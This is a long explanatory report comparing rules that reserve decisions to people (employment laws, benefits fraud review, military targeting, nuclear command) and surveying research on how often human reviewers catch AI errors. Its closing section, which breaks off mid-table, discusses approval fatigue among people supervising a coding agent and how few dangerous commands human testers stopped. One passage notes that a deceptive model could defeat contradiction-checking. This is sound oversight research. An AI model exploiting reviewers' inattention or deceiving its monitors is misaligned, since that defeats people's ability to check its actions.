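The scale keeps officials from spending time on trivial cases, but the rating depends heavily on how the department answers its own questionnaire. The department might rate a one-month hold as short-term and reversible because the office pays the money back if it was wrong, but repayment would not undo the lasting harm to a family that lost its flat in that month.

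### "Solely", "primarily" and "materially influence"

Suppose an employer dismissed 100 people last year. In 10 cases, software sent the dismissal letter by itself. In 30, a manager looked at little except the software's score, in 40 the score was one of several factors, and in 20 nobody used the score.

| Wording | Dismissals covered | What the law then demands |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely", read literally | 10 | A ban, with exceptions (GDPR) |
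| "Solely", ignoring symbolic involvement | Up to 40 | The same ban |
| "Primarily relies" | 40 | Corroboration and notice; a ban for the ten with no human part (SB 947) |
| "Materially influence" | 80 | Notice, explanation and review on request (Colorado) |

Laws with wider wording require less of the employer. Legislators seem to have accepted either a strict rule for few decisions or a mild one for many, presumably because a strict rule for all 80 decisions would meet fierce resistance. The narrow wording is also easier to evade. If "solely" is read literally, an employer can escape the rule by adding a person who clicks to approve. To escape "materially influence", it has to stop giving the score any real weight.

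European courts have interpreted "solely" broadly. SCHUFA's credit score can count as a solely automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it, even when a human loan officer could in principle decide otherwise. That brings the European test close to California's "primarily relies". No statute or guidance defines how much reliance is primary, and Crowell & Moring expect the phrase to be the main point of dispute in early cases under SB 947. An employer could argue that a score given 45 per cent of the weight was not primary, but few managers could honestly put a percentage on how much a score influenced them.

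### One dismissal under each rule

A warehouse company uses software that combines lateness, scanning speed and complaints into a misconduct score from 0 to 100. An employee scores 91, and the software recommends dismissal. His manager has the authority to reject the recommendation. She reads only the score and the recommendation, and dismisses him after two minutes.

The result depends on where the warehouse is and on what she does. In the second version, she spends 20 minutes on his file, hears his side and then agrees with the score. In the third, she decides based on witness statements before she sees the score. The table assumes that all the laws are in force and that the company is large enough for California's privacy rules to apply.

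| Rule | Two minutes, score only | 20 minutes with the file | Decided before seeing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| UK rules | Generally allowed, with notice and human intervention on request | Those safeguards no longer apply | Those safeguards no longer apply |
| California SB 947 | Forbidden | Allowed; notice required if she relied primarily on the score | Allowed |
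| California privacy regulations | Prior notice, and an opt-out or a human appeal | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Allowed, with an explanation and review on request | The same | Not covered |
| AI Act | High-risk system; oversight duties apply | The same | The same |

California forbids sole reliance on the score and requires corroboration for primary reliance. The manager did not attempt any corroboration, so it hardly matters whether she relied on the score solely or primarily. The company's best defence would be to prove that she relied on something else, such as her memory of working with the man. In Europe the company could say that she had the power to refuse, but after the Uber ruling it would also have to show that she used her judgment. The two minutes she spent are evidence that she did not, though none of these laws sets a minimum time and a manager who already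 knew the file could decide properly that quickly. Looking only at the score would not be enough, however long she took.

Article 22 might also apply to the careful manager's decisions. If she and her colleagues follow the score in 99 cases out of 100, a court might apply the SCHUFA reasoning and treat the score as the decision, however long they spend on each file. The company would then need to show that the managers reached the same results for their own reasons.

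Under the AI Act, the system is high-risk in all three versions, however long she took, because it profiles employees and is intended for decisions on dismissal, a use listed in Annex III. A regulator would ask whether the provider made the score understandable and whether the company gave her training, authority and support. A breach could lead to a fine, but the Act has no provision that makes the dismissal void.

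SB 1120 does not apply because nobody made a medical decision, and Article 14(5) does not apply because nobody identified the man by his face. Canada's directive binds federal departments, not private warehouses. If a department had used the software and rated it at level III, the manager's click might satisfy the rule's literal wording, since a person made the final decision. Ordinary employment law also applies, so an unfair dismissal can be unlawful even if using the score was lawful.

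If the man were a self-employed driver, SB 947 would not protect him, and Colorado's Act probably would not either, because it covers work that creates an employment relationship. Article 22 would protect him, as it protected drivers in Amsterdam, and so would California's privacy regulations.

### Arguments against reserving decisions

Reserving a decision to a person has drawbacks, and they may fall on people other than the employer or the office. If an officer had to approve every claim in the benefits office, she would have to rush her reviews or make families wait longer for their money. A claimant may care more about being paid quickly than about having a person approve the claim.

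People are also inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants while another in the same court granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between cases can hardly explain a gap that large. People can discriminate too. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers matched fictitious job applications, and those with typically white names received about 50 per cent more calls than those with typically Black names.

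Software may make well-defined predictions better than people do. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records from New York City to simulate bail decisions. They estimated that courts using an algorithm to rank defendants by risk could have jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people before trial without more crime. Judges may care about things the simulation left out, but the estimate suggests that letting them overrule the algorithm could keep many people in jail unnecessarily. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people have a general claim to a human decision-maker and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve them better.

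These findings do not show that any particular piece of software is fair. A model trained on the Miami judges' decisions could reproduce their average prejudice with perfect consistency. A mistake in software would also affect more people than a harsh judge does in her own courtroom, because a bad rule in the fraud score applies to every household that the office scores.

#### Dignity

The first reply is that a person deserves to have someone consider her as an individual before doing her serious harm. Binns (2022) connects this with individual justice, the idea that each case should be judged on its own merits, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*. A scoring system treats a claimant like others who share her recorded features. If the €1,900 deposit was her brother's contribution to their mother's funeral, an officer can see why it should not count, even though the system has no data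 field for funeral contributions.

The funeral example is partly about accuracy, and better data might resolve that part. But suppose the software got exactly the same cases wrong as the officer. Many people would still object to being dismissed or imprisoned by it, though few would mind if it issued their parking tickets. So the argument from dignity is strongest when the stakes are high and the decision passes judgment on someone. It does not support having an officer approve holds without reading them, because she does not consider the claimant either.

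#### Contestability

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a right to challenge automated decisions, backed by proper procedures. To use such a right, a claimant needs the reasons for the decision, a chance to offer new evidence and someone with the power to change the result. Rerunning the same model on the same data would not be an adequate review, because it would produce the same result.

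This justifies a human appeal but not necessarily a human first decision. It fits the British and Colorado approach better than Article 22's ban. But appeals depend on people having the time, knowledge and nerve to bring them, and a claimant who has just lost her income may have none of these. The case for involving a person at the start is therefore stronger when the harm comes quickly or the people affected seldom appeal.

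#### Responsibility

The last reply is that somebody should have to answer for a decision that harms a person, and software cannot. This is the tracing condition again, and it does not specify who should answer. The head of the fraud team, who chose the threshold of 80 and could have tested it on known cases, may deserve more of the responsibility than an officer who receives 500 scores and has no say in how they are produced. A law that requires only the officer's decision could leave nobody accountable for the choice of threshold, which matters more.

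The replies support reserving some decisions to people, rather than all of them. The benefits office could let software approve the 9,500 claims that score below 80, so those families don't wait for an officer. For each of the 500 proposed holds, it could require an officer to read the file and give the claimant a chance to explain the deposit before payments stop, and a different officer to hear any appeal. The head of the fraud team would sign off on the threshold. With the workload described earlier, the first officer would have about 19 minutes per case, including time spent waiting for claimants to answer the phone.

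## Human decisions on the use of force

A benefits office can repay a claimant whose money it wrongly held back, but an army cannot undo a mistaken strike. The laws that reserve decisions about jobs and benefits mostly stop short of the battlefield. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. Governments often promise instead that "a human decides" on the use of force, which can refer to at least four different decisions:

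- building a target list, which settles whom or what the force may attack at all;
- approving one target, such as a particular person or building on that list;
- launching a weapon that will choose its own target, such as a drone sent to search a valley for tanks;
- authorising the use of nuclear weapons.

A person can make one decision about the use of force while software largely determines another, and a careful decision can rest on an earlier bad one. During the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck a school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Neither report establishes that AI chose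 the target. But an officer who approves targets from a list with such an error can follow the procedure correctly and still authorize a strike that kills children.

The table compares the decisions reserved for people in a Pentagon directive, an American statute, a statement by the American and Chinese presidents, and a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

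| Rule or proposal | Target list | One target | Launching a weapon that chooses | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Only for semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, with "appropriate" judgment | No separate rule |
| ICRC proposal | No | Yes, if the target is a person | Yes, within set limits | No separate rule |
| US statute, December 2024 | No | No | No | Yes, as national policy |
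| US–China statement, November 2024 | No | No | No | Yes, as a political commitment |

None of them expressly reserves the target list, although AI can already do much of that work.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

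The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. If an officer sends a missile after six tanks she has seen on a road, the missile is semi-autonomous. If she sends it to destroy any tank of that model in the valley, it is autonomous, because the directive does not count a type of tank as a specific group. The directive allows both, although in the second case she decides to launch without approving the individual targets.

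An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Most such weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military starts using them. The main exceptions are weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

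#### Judgment and control

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "human judgment" means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. It also quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment varies between weapons and situations.

"Meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners prefer, sounds stricter than the directive's standard of appropriate human judgment. Whether it is stricter in practice depends on how it is defined. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions, for example, do not require anyone to approve each shot. The directive partly overlaps with these conditions because it requires training, testing and an interface that operators can understand. But it lets the Department decide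 how much judgment is appropriate, whereas tracking and tracing are conditions that the Department could fail to meet.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the current version for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 original. A flexible standard is useful because a ship's missile defences and a drone over a city need different kinds of supervision, but it also means that outsiders can rarely show that the Department has broken the rule.

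Outsiders also know little about how the Department applies it. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review (DefenseScoop, 2023). In August 2023, an official told DefenseScoop that the process had started but was classified. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver.

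A review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives some indirect evidence. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials on 10 military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only 10 of more than 300 projects. Even so, a commitment to monitor a system means little if the people building it do not know whether anyone will.

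#### The 2026 update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September, and called for annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, but the Department may have issued one without publishing it. The law requires the Department to tell the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

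The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. A system with a supervisor and a working stop button could meet that definition without the supervisor approving any target.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require an operator in the loop, and it sets out an approval process for weapons that choose targets by themselves. The official may have meant that a person always activates the weapon, which is a much weaker assurance than most readers would take from the quote.

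The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more of this into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft defence bill would require the Department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgment, whereas the directive requires only that systems be designed to allow it. Systems would also need a way for people to intervene and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon, and Congress did not appear to have settled the final bill by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Department is building a new command for autonomous warfare and wants it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

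### Lavender

The best-known account of AI in target selection is *'Lavender'*, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. It is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described Lavender, a system that did not fire weapons but scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, the sources said, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

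According to the sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand, found that about 90 per cent had been marked correctly, and then approved wide use of the list. One source said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. His check was mainly to make sure that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

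At 20 seconds each, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If 10 per cent were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes, and a check of the target's sex would catch only the women among them. A civilian man who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone would pass. Nobody has established how many of the people on the list the army attacked.

The Israeli military rejected the account in a statement that the Guardian published. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives.

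Some of this conflict may be only apparent, because a database can contain scores, and analysts under pressure can skip an independent examination that a directive requires. But the accounts also disagree about what analysts checked. The central charge is wrong for cases in which analysts routinely checked other intelligence for each person, but if they usually checked only the person's sex, they mostly did not carry out the required examination.

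The sources are anonymous, and no independent investigator has published an examination of the software or its logs. Several important points therefore remain unverified:

- whether 20 seconds was typical or came from a few officers in the first weeks;
- how the army defined a mistake when it measured 90 per cent accuracy;
- how often analysts rejected a name;
- what other intelligence they had seen before those 20 seconds began.

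The last point matters because 20 seconds might be enough for a final look at a file that someone else had already examined. The sources' account suggests that often nobody had. An audit trail with the same fields as the entry for claim 4412 would largely settle whether anyone had, but the military controls any such records.

Abraham also describes a book by a commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about building a "target machine". The book gives frequent changes of phone and address as examples of suspicious features. Nobody outside the military knows whether Lavender used these features. If it did, the tracking condition would be hard to meet, because war also forces civilians to move and replace their phones.

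People made the most consequential choices in this account. Sources said that in the early weeks commanders permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant targeted. The military replied that it assesses proportionality for each strike individually. If the sources are right, a person set that limit and the system applied it in thousands of decisions, so closer human control of the software would not have made the policy more humane.

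Lavender would probably fall outside Directive 3000.09 if the United States used it, because the directive covers weapon systems and a person still orders each strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date and that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Lavender supports that view, because a rule that applies only when a machine releases the bomb would not cover software that has already chosen the target.

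### The argument from speed

Some militaries argue that human approval will soon take too long. New American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not published, states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It foresees systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. It also warns against over-reliance on AI and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon said in response to the report that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

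The argument for letting a system fire without human approval of each shot is strongest in missile defence. Suppose a ship detects 12 missiles 20 kilometres away, flying at 900 metres per second. They will arrive in about 22 seconds, which leaves less than two seconds to approve each interception. A person who has to approve every shot will probably lose the ship. Because the intended targets are missiles, a mistaken shot is also less likely to kill anyone, though a defence system can mistake an airliner for an attacker.

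Jamming creates a similar problem. If a drone loses its radio link, no one can approve its attack, and a force that requires approval may have to call the attack off. The argument also has a competitive version, in which a force that waits for its officers to decide loses to one that does not. That version sets no limit on automation, because each side's automation gives the other a reason to automate further.

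Lavender's reported use was different, because a person asleep at home leaves more time for a decision than a missile 22 seconds away. Some targets move, and an army may lose its chance if it waits, but the officers were short of time largely because commanders wanted many targets quickly. The army could have spent ten minutes on each name instead of 20 seconds if it had approved fewer names.

Where seconds really do matter, a commander can decide earlier. She approves a type of target, an area and a period, and the weapon may act only within those limits. Suppose she wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars:

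| | Narrow order | Broad order |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One model of military radar, while transmitting | Any military vehicle |
| Area | 10 by 10 km | 100 by 100 km |
| Duration | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Area × time | 50 km²-hours | 120,000 km²-hours |

The last row is a crude measure of how much she has to foresee, and it is 2,400 times as large for the broad order. For the narrow order, she can study recent images of the area and find out whether there is a hospital near a radar. Nobody could do that for an order covering 10,000 square kilometres for half a day. A human decides to launch in both cases, but she has a reasonable idea of what she has decided only when the order is narrow.

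The time limit also works like the expiry of an access token. If jamming cuts the link, nobody can withdraw the order, and the attack ends only because the weapon stops by itself after 30 minutes.

Limits set in advance cannot cover everything that may change during an attack. An ambulance may park beside a radar ten minutes after launch. Soldiers may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, which makes it unlawful to attack them, and a sensor may not recognise either. Limits therefore work much better when the targets are radars than when they are people. Commanders under pressure may also widen the limits until they restrict very little, so someone has to compare the orders with the results and tighten the limits.

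### The talks on conventional weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts finished its "elements for an instrument" in September 2026. Anews reports that members reached consensus on them without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

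The group's public drafts of 2025 described the weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening. They called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines the American term with the campaigners'. They also proposed limits on types of target, duration, area and scale. The final elements, which came from these drafts, may be weaker because every state had to accept them.

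The convention's review conference in Geneva ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. It gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Infocom, a Greek outlet, reports that decisions require the consent of all 128 parties, that Russian objections weakened the result, and that some formal sessions were cancelled because of disputes over procedure.

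The main positions differ on whether the world needs new law:

- The ICRC said that it "regrets" the failure to agree on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Anews. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Its 2021 position lists the restrictions: limits on types of target, duration, area and scale, use only where civilians are absent, and supervision by people who can intervene in time.
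- States that seek a treaty argue that the experts' work is ready to use. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that its draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.
- The United States does not support a ban. In a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, it argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.
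- Russia told the UN in 2024 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions. It accepted the importance of human control but wanted each state to choose the forms it takes.

The American claim about accuracy could be true of some weapons, but it does not settle the case against a treaty, because a treaty could permit those weapons and ban the others. The Russian position has a more basic weakness, because if each state chooses its own form of control, other states have no common standard for judging that choice.

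Speaking jointly with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) said that states had used the consensus rule to block progress for years. Treaty supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. But the United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave much of the world's development of these weapons unregulated.

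### Nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account included the same point. The commitment is not a treaty, does not define its terms and does not provide for inspections.

A month later Congress passed section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's new draft would go further and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

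All of these texts concentrate on the final decision, which depends heavily on what the decision-maker has been told. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If a president had minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack, the decision would be under human control in the sense of the Lima statement. But if the president had no independent way to check the warning, the software's output might have determined the decision.

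The framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 of October 2024 prohibited removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. A later memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex might.

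Neither the Lima statement nor the American statute gives either country a way to verify what the other does. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to identify the program that filters warning data in a command bunker. Neither country is likely to let the other read its code, and an inspector who did read it would not know whether the same code was running the next day. Even complete knowledge of the software would not show whether the person making the final decision was likely to question its output.

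## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Researchers can measure how often people question an AI system's outputs and whether the ones they question are wrong. A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overturning a correct one. Laws that require human review mostly aim to prevent the first failure. Overturning correct outputs can do more damage, because a system good enough to use normally produces far more correct outputs than wrong ones.

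### Two error rates

Suppose 500 of the month's 10,000 fraud scores are wrong, meaning that they put a claim on the wrong side of the threshold of 80. (These are not the same as the 500 scores that lead to holds, though the two groups overlap.) An officer reviews all 10,000. She catches 40 per cent of the wrong scores and overturns 5 per cent of the correct ones:

| | 500 wrong scores | 9,500 correct scores |
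|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 300, which stay wrong | 9,025, which stay correct |
| She overturns | 200, which she corrects | 475, which she spoils |

After her review the office has 775 errors. It would have had 500 if nobody had looked.

Review reduces errors only if the officer corrects more scores than she spoils. Since she corrects 200, she must overturn fewer than 200 of the 9,500 correct ones, or about 2.1 per cent. The general formula is:

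break-even rate of wrongful overrides = share of wrong outputs caught × system's error rate ÷ (1 − system's error rate)

For this officer, that is 0.40 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.021. Equivalently, more than half of her overrides have to be right, but only 200 of her 675 are.

As the system improves, the reviewer can overturn a smaller share of its correct scores before she adds more errors than she corrects. The limit would be 10 per cent of correct scores if the system were wrong about 20 per cent of claims, but only 0.4 per cent if it were wrong about 1 per cent.

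The result also depends on which cases she reviews. Suppose 150 of the 500 proposed holds are wrong and she reviews only the holds. At the same two rates, she releases 60 payments to honest claimants and about 18 that the office should have held. Total errors fall from 500 to about 458, whereas they rose when she reviewed every case. The office may also consider stopping an honest family's income five times as bad as paying a dishonest claimant, in which case it can tolerate up to five wrongful releases for every wrong hold she catches.

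### How many errors people find

An officer who catches 40 per cent of the wrong scores is doing fairly well by the standards of the research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which researchers planted major errors in scientific papers and sent the papers to peer reviewers. In one trial, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. The reviewers were checking work done by people, so automation bias cannot explain the errors they missed.

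Wrong advice from a system makes detection harder still. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy was roughly 80 per cent, but fell to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. Accuracy fell less among more experienced radiologists, but it still fell. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the same experiment to rebut the assumption that automation does not influence human judgment, one of 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight that it lists. The experiment was small, with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms.

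A better system can also make its reviewers perform worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that recruiters with a high-quality AI system read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose system the researchers had deliberately made imperfect. A more accurate fraud score could therefore reduce both the share of errors the officer catches and the number of wrongful overrides she can make before her review does more harm than good.

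Most of these figures cover only missed errors. The people who read agents' records for Dai and colleagues also judged some correct work to be wrong. An officer with the same rates would catch 37 per cent of the wrong scores but overturn 10 per cent of the correct ones. Across 10,000 scores, this would raise the number of errors from 500 to 1,265.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals resist discriminatory advice. The experiment began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who played applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a borrowed sum to pay back.

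The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

A study in the summer of 2023 had 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking choose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told those with AI which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected the grade.

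| Group | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Bias against men disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Discriminated against women | Discriminated against Italians |

The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, but they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That modest influence was still enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

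Participants with AI advice failed in both ways that the detection model describes. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more than participants without it. So they rejected much useful advice without rejecting the discriminatory advice more often. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this pattern as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The payment scheme makes the result harder to interpret, because participants who wanted to earn the most had a reason to follow the generic model and ignore the warning. The generic models predicted performance with about 91 or 92 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for the fair ones, though the researchers did not check these figures on separate data. The experiment therefore shows that professionals did not use their freedom to prevent discrimination, but not that they were unable to recognise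 it. Many employers create a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

### People, AI and the two together

Another assumption on the EDPS list is that a person and a machine work better together. The best test compares the results of the person alone, the AI alone and the two combined. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a second analysis restricted to generative AI and based on almost entirely different studies. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers.

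The results use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation so that researchers can compare tests with different scales. A positive number means the combination performed better.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 allow the second comparison |

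People usually do better with AI than without it, but the two together usually do worse than whichever is better alone. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is sometimes higher by luck. The 2026 figures depend on software that may have misread papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves and used a model from a different family to check more. Even so, two analyses with different methods and hardly any shared studies found the same pattern.

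The average conceals cases in which review helped a lot. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI alone, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team used the same screen design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for two of its tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
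| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI alone made 27 mistakes for every 100 photographs and the same number for every 100 hotel reviews. A person working with the AI made ten mistakes per 100 photographs, but 31 per 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI if they are good at the task themselves, but not if they are barely better than chance, as they were with the hotel reviews.

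Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the underlying difficulty in a passage that the EDPS quotes. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The scholar Ben Green draws on similar evidence to criticise policies that require human oversight. But the comparison with the AI alone does not settle what a benefits office should do, because the experiments measure only performance on a defined task, and an office may want an officer involved for other reasons.

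### Confirmation bias

Even reviewers with enough time to check may look mainly for support for the answer they already have. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with questions about law, medicine (including surgery) and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the language model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It got 75 per cent of the questions right, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have got the same score.

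In the first study, 192 people made an initial guess and then questioned a chatbot, spending about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, still significantly below the model's own. Half had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group reached 73 per cent and the other 69, a difference too small to rule out chance. But on the questions the model got wrong, those who had read both arguments did clearly better. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

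In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model had originally given the wrong one. In 40 of them, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had simply argued for the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilfully deceptive.

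The second study gave people far more time than the benefits office could. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, or 16 hours in all. They saw the model's answer before they began, and one group also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. That group's accuracy was 73 per cent, against 74 for the group without suggestions, so neither did better than the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting the model's answers without checking them.

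The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They may have counted every detail they could confirm as evidence for the conclusion. In the benefits office, an officer who checks that the €1,900 deposit arrived on 27 February might feel surer that the claimant is hiding income, although the date has no bearing on that.

Ten other people answered the questions without AI and also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50 and 58. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing the model's answers may lower the best reviewers' scores and raise those of the weakest.

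Both studies used models from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are probably harder to spot. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment in which people using a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people without it. The participants' own knowledge seems to explain much of that success. They answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest, which works less well as models answer more questions correctly.

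### Approval rates in use

Studies outside the laboratory usually measure how often people follow the system's recommendations. Spanish police use VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The evidence from coding agents is more detailed. Anthropic's agent Claude Code runs commands on a programmer's computer and, in its original default setting, asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Users approved 93 per cent of requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure cited by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026 they approved 97 per cent,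 according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that an automatic classifier would take over most of these decisions for many customers.

Anthropic also compared people with the classifier on commands known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a site for software developers, gives the details:

| | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) |
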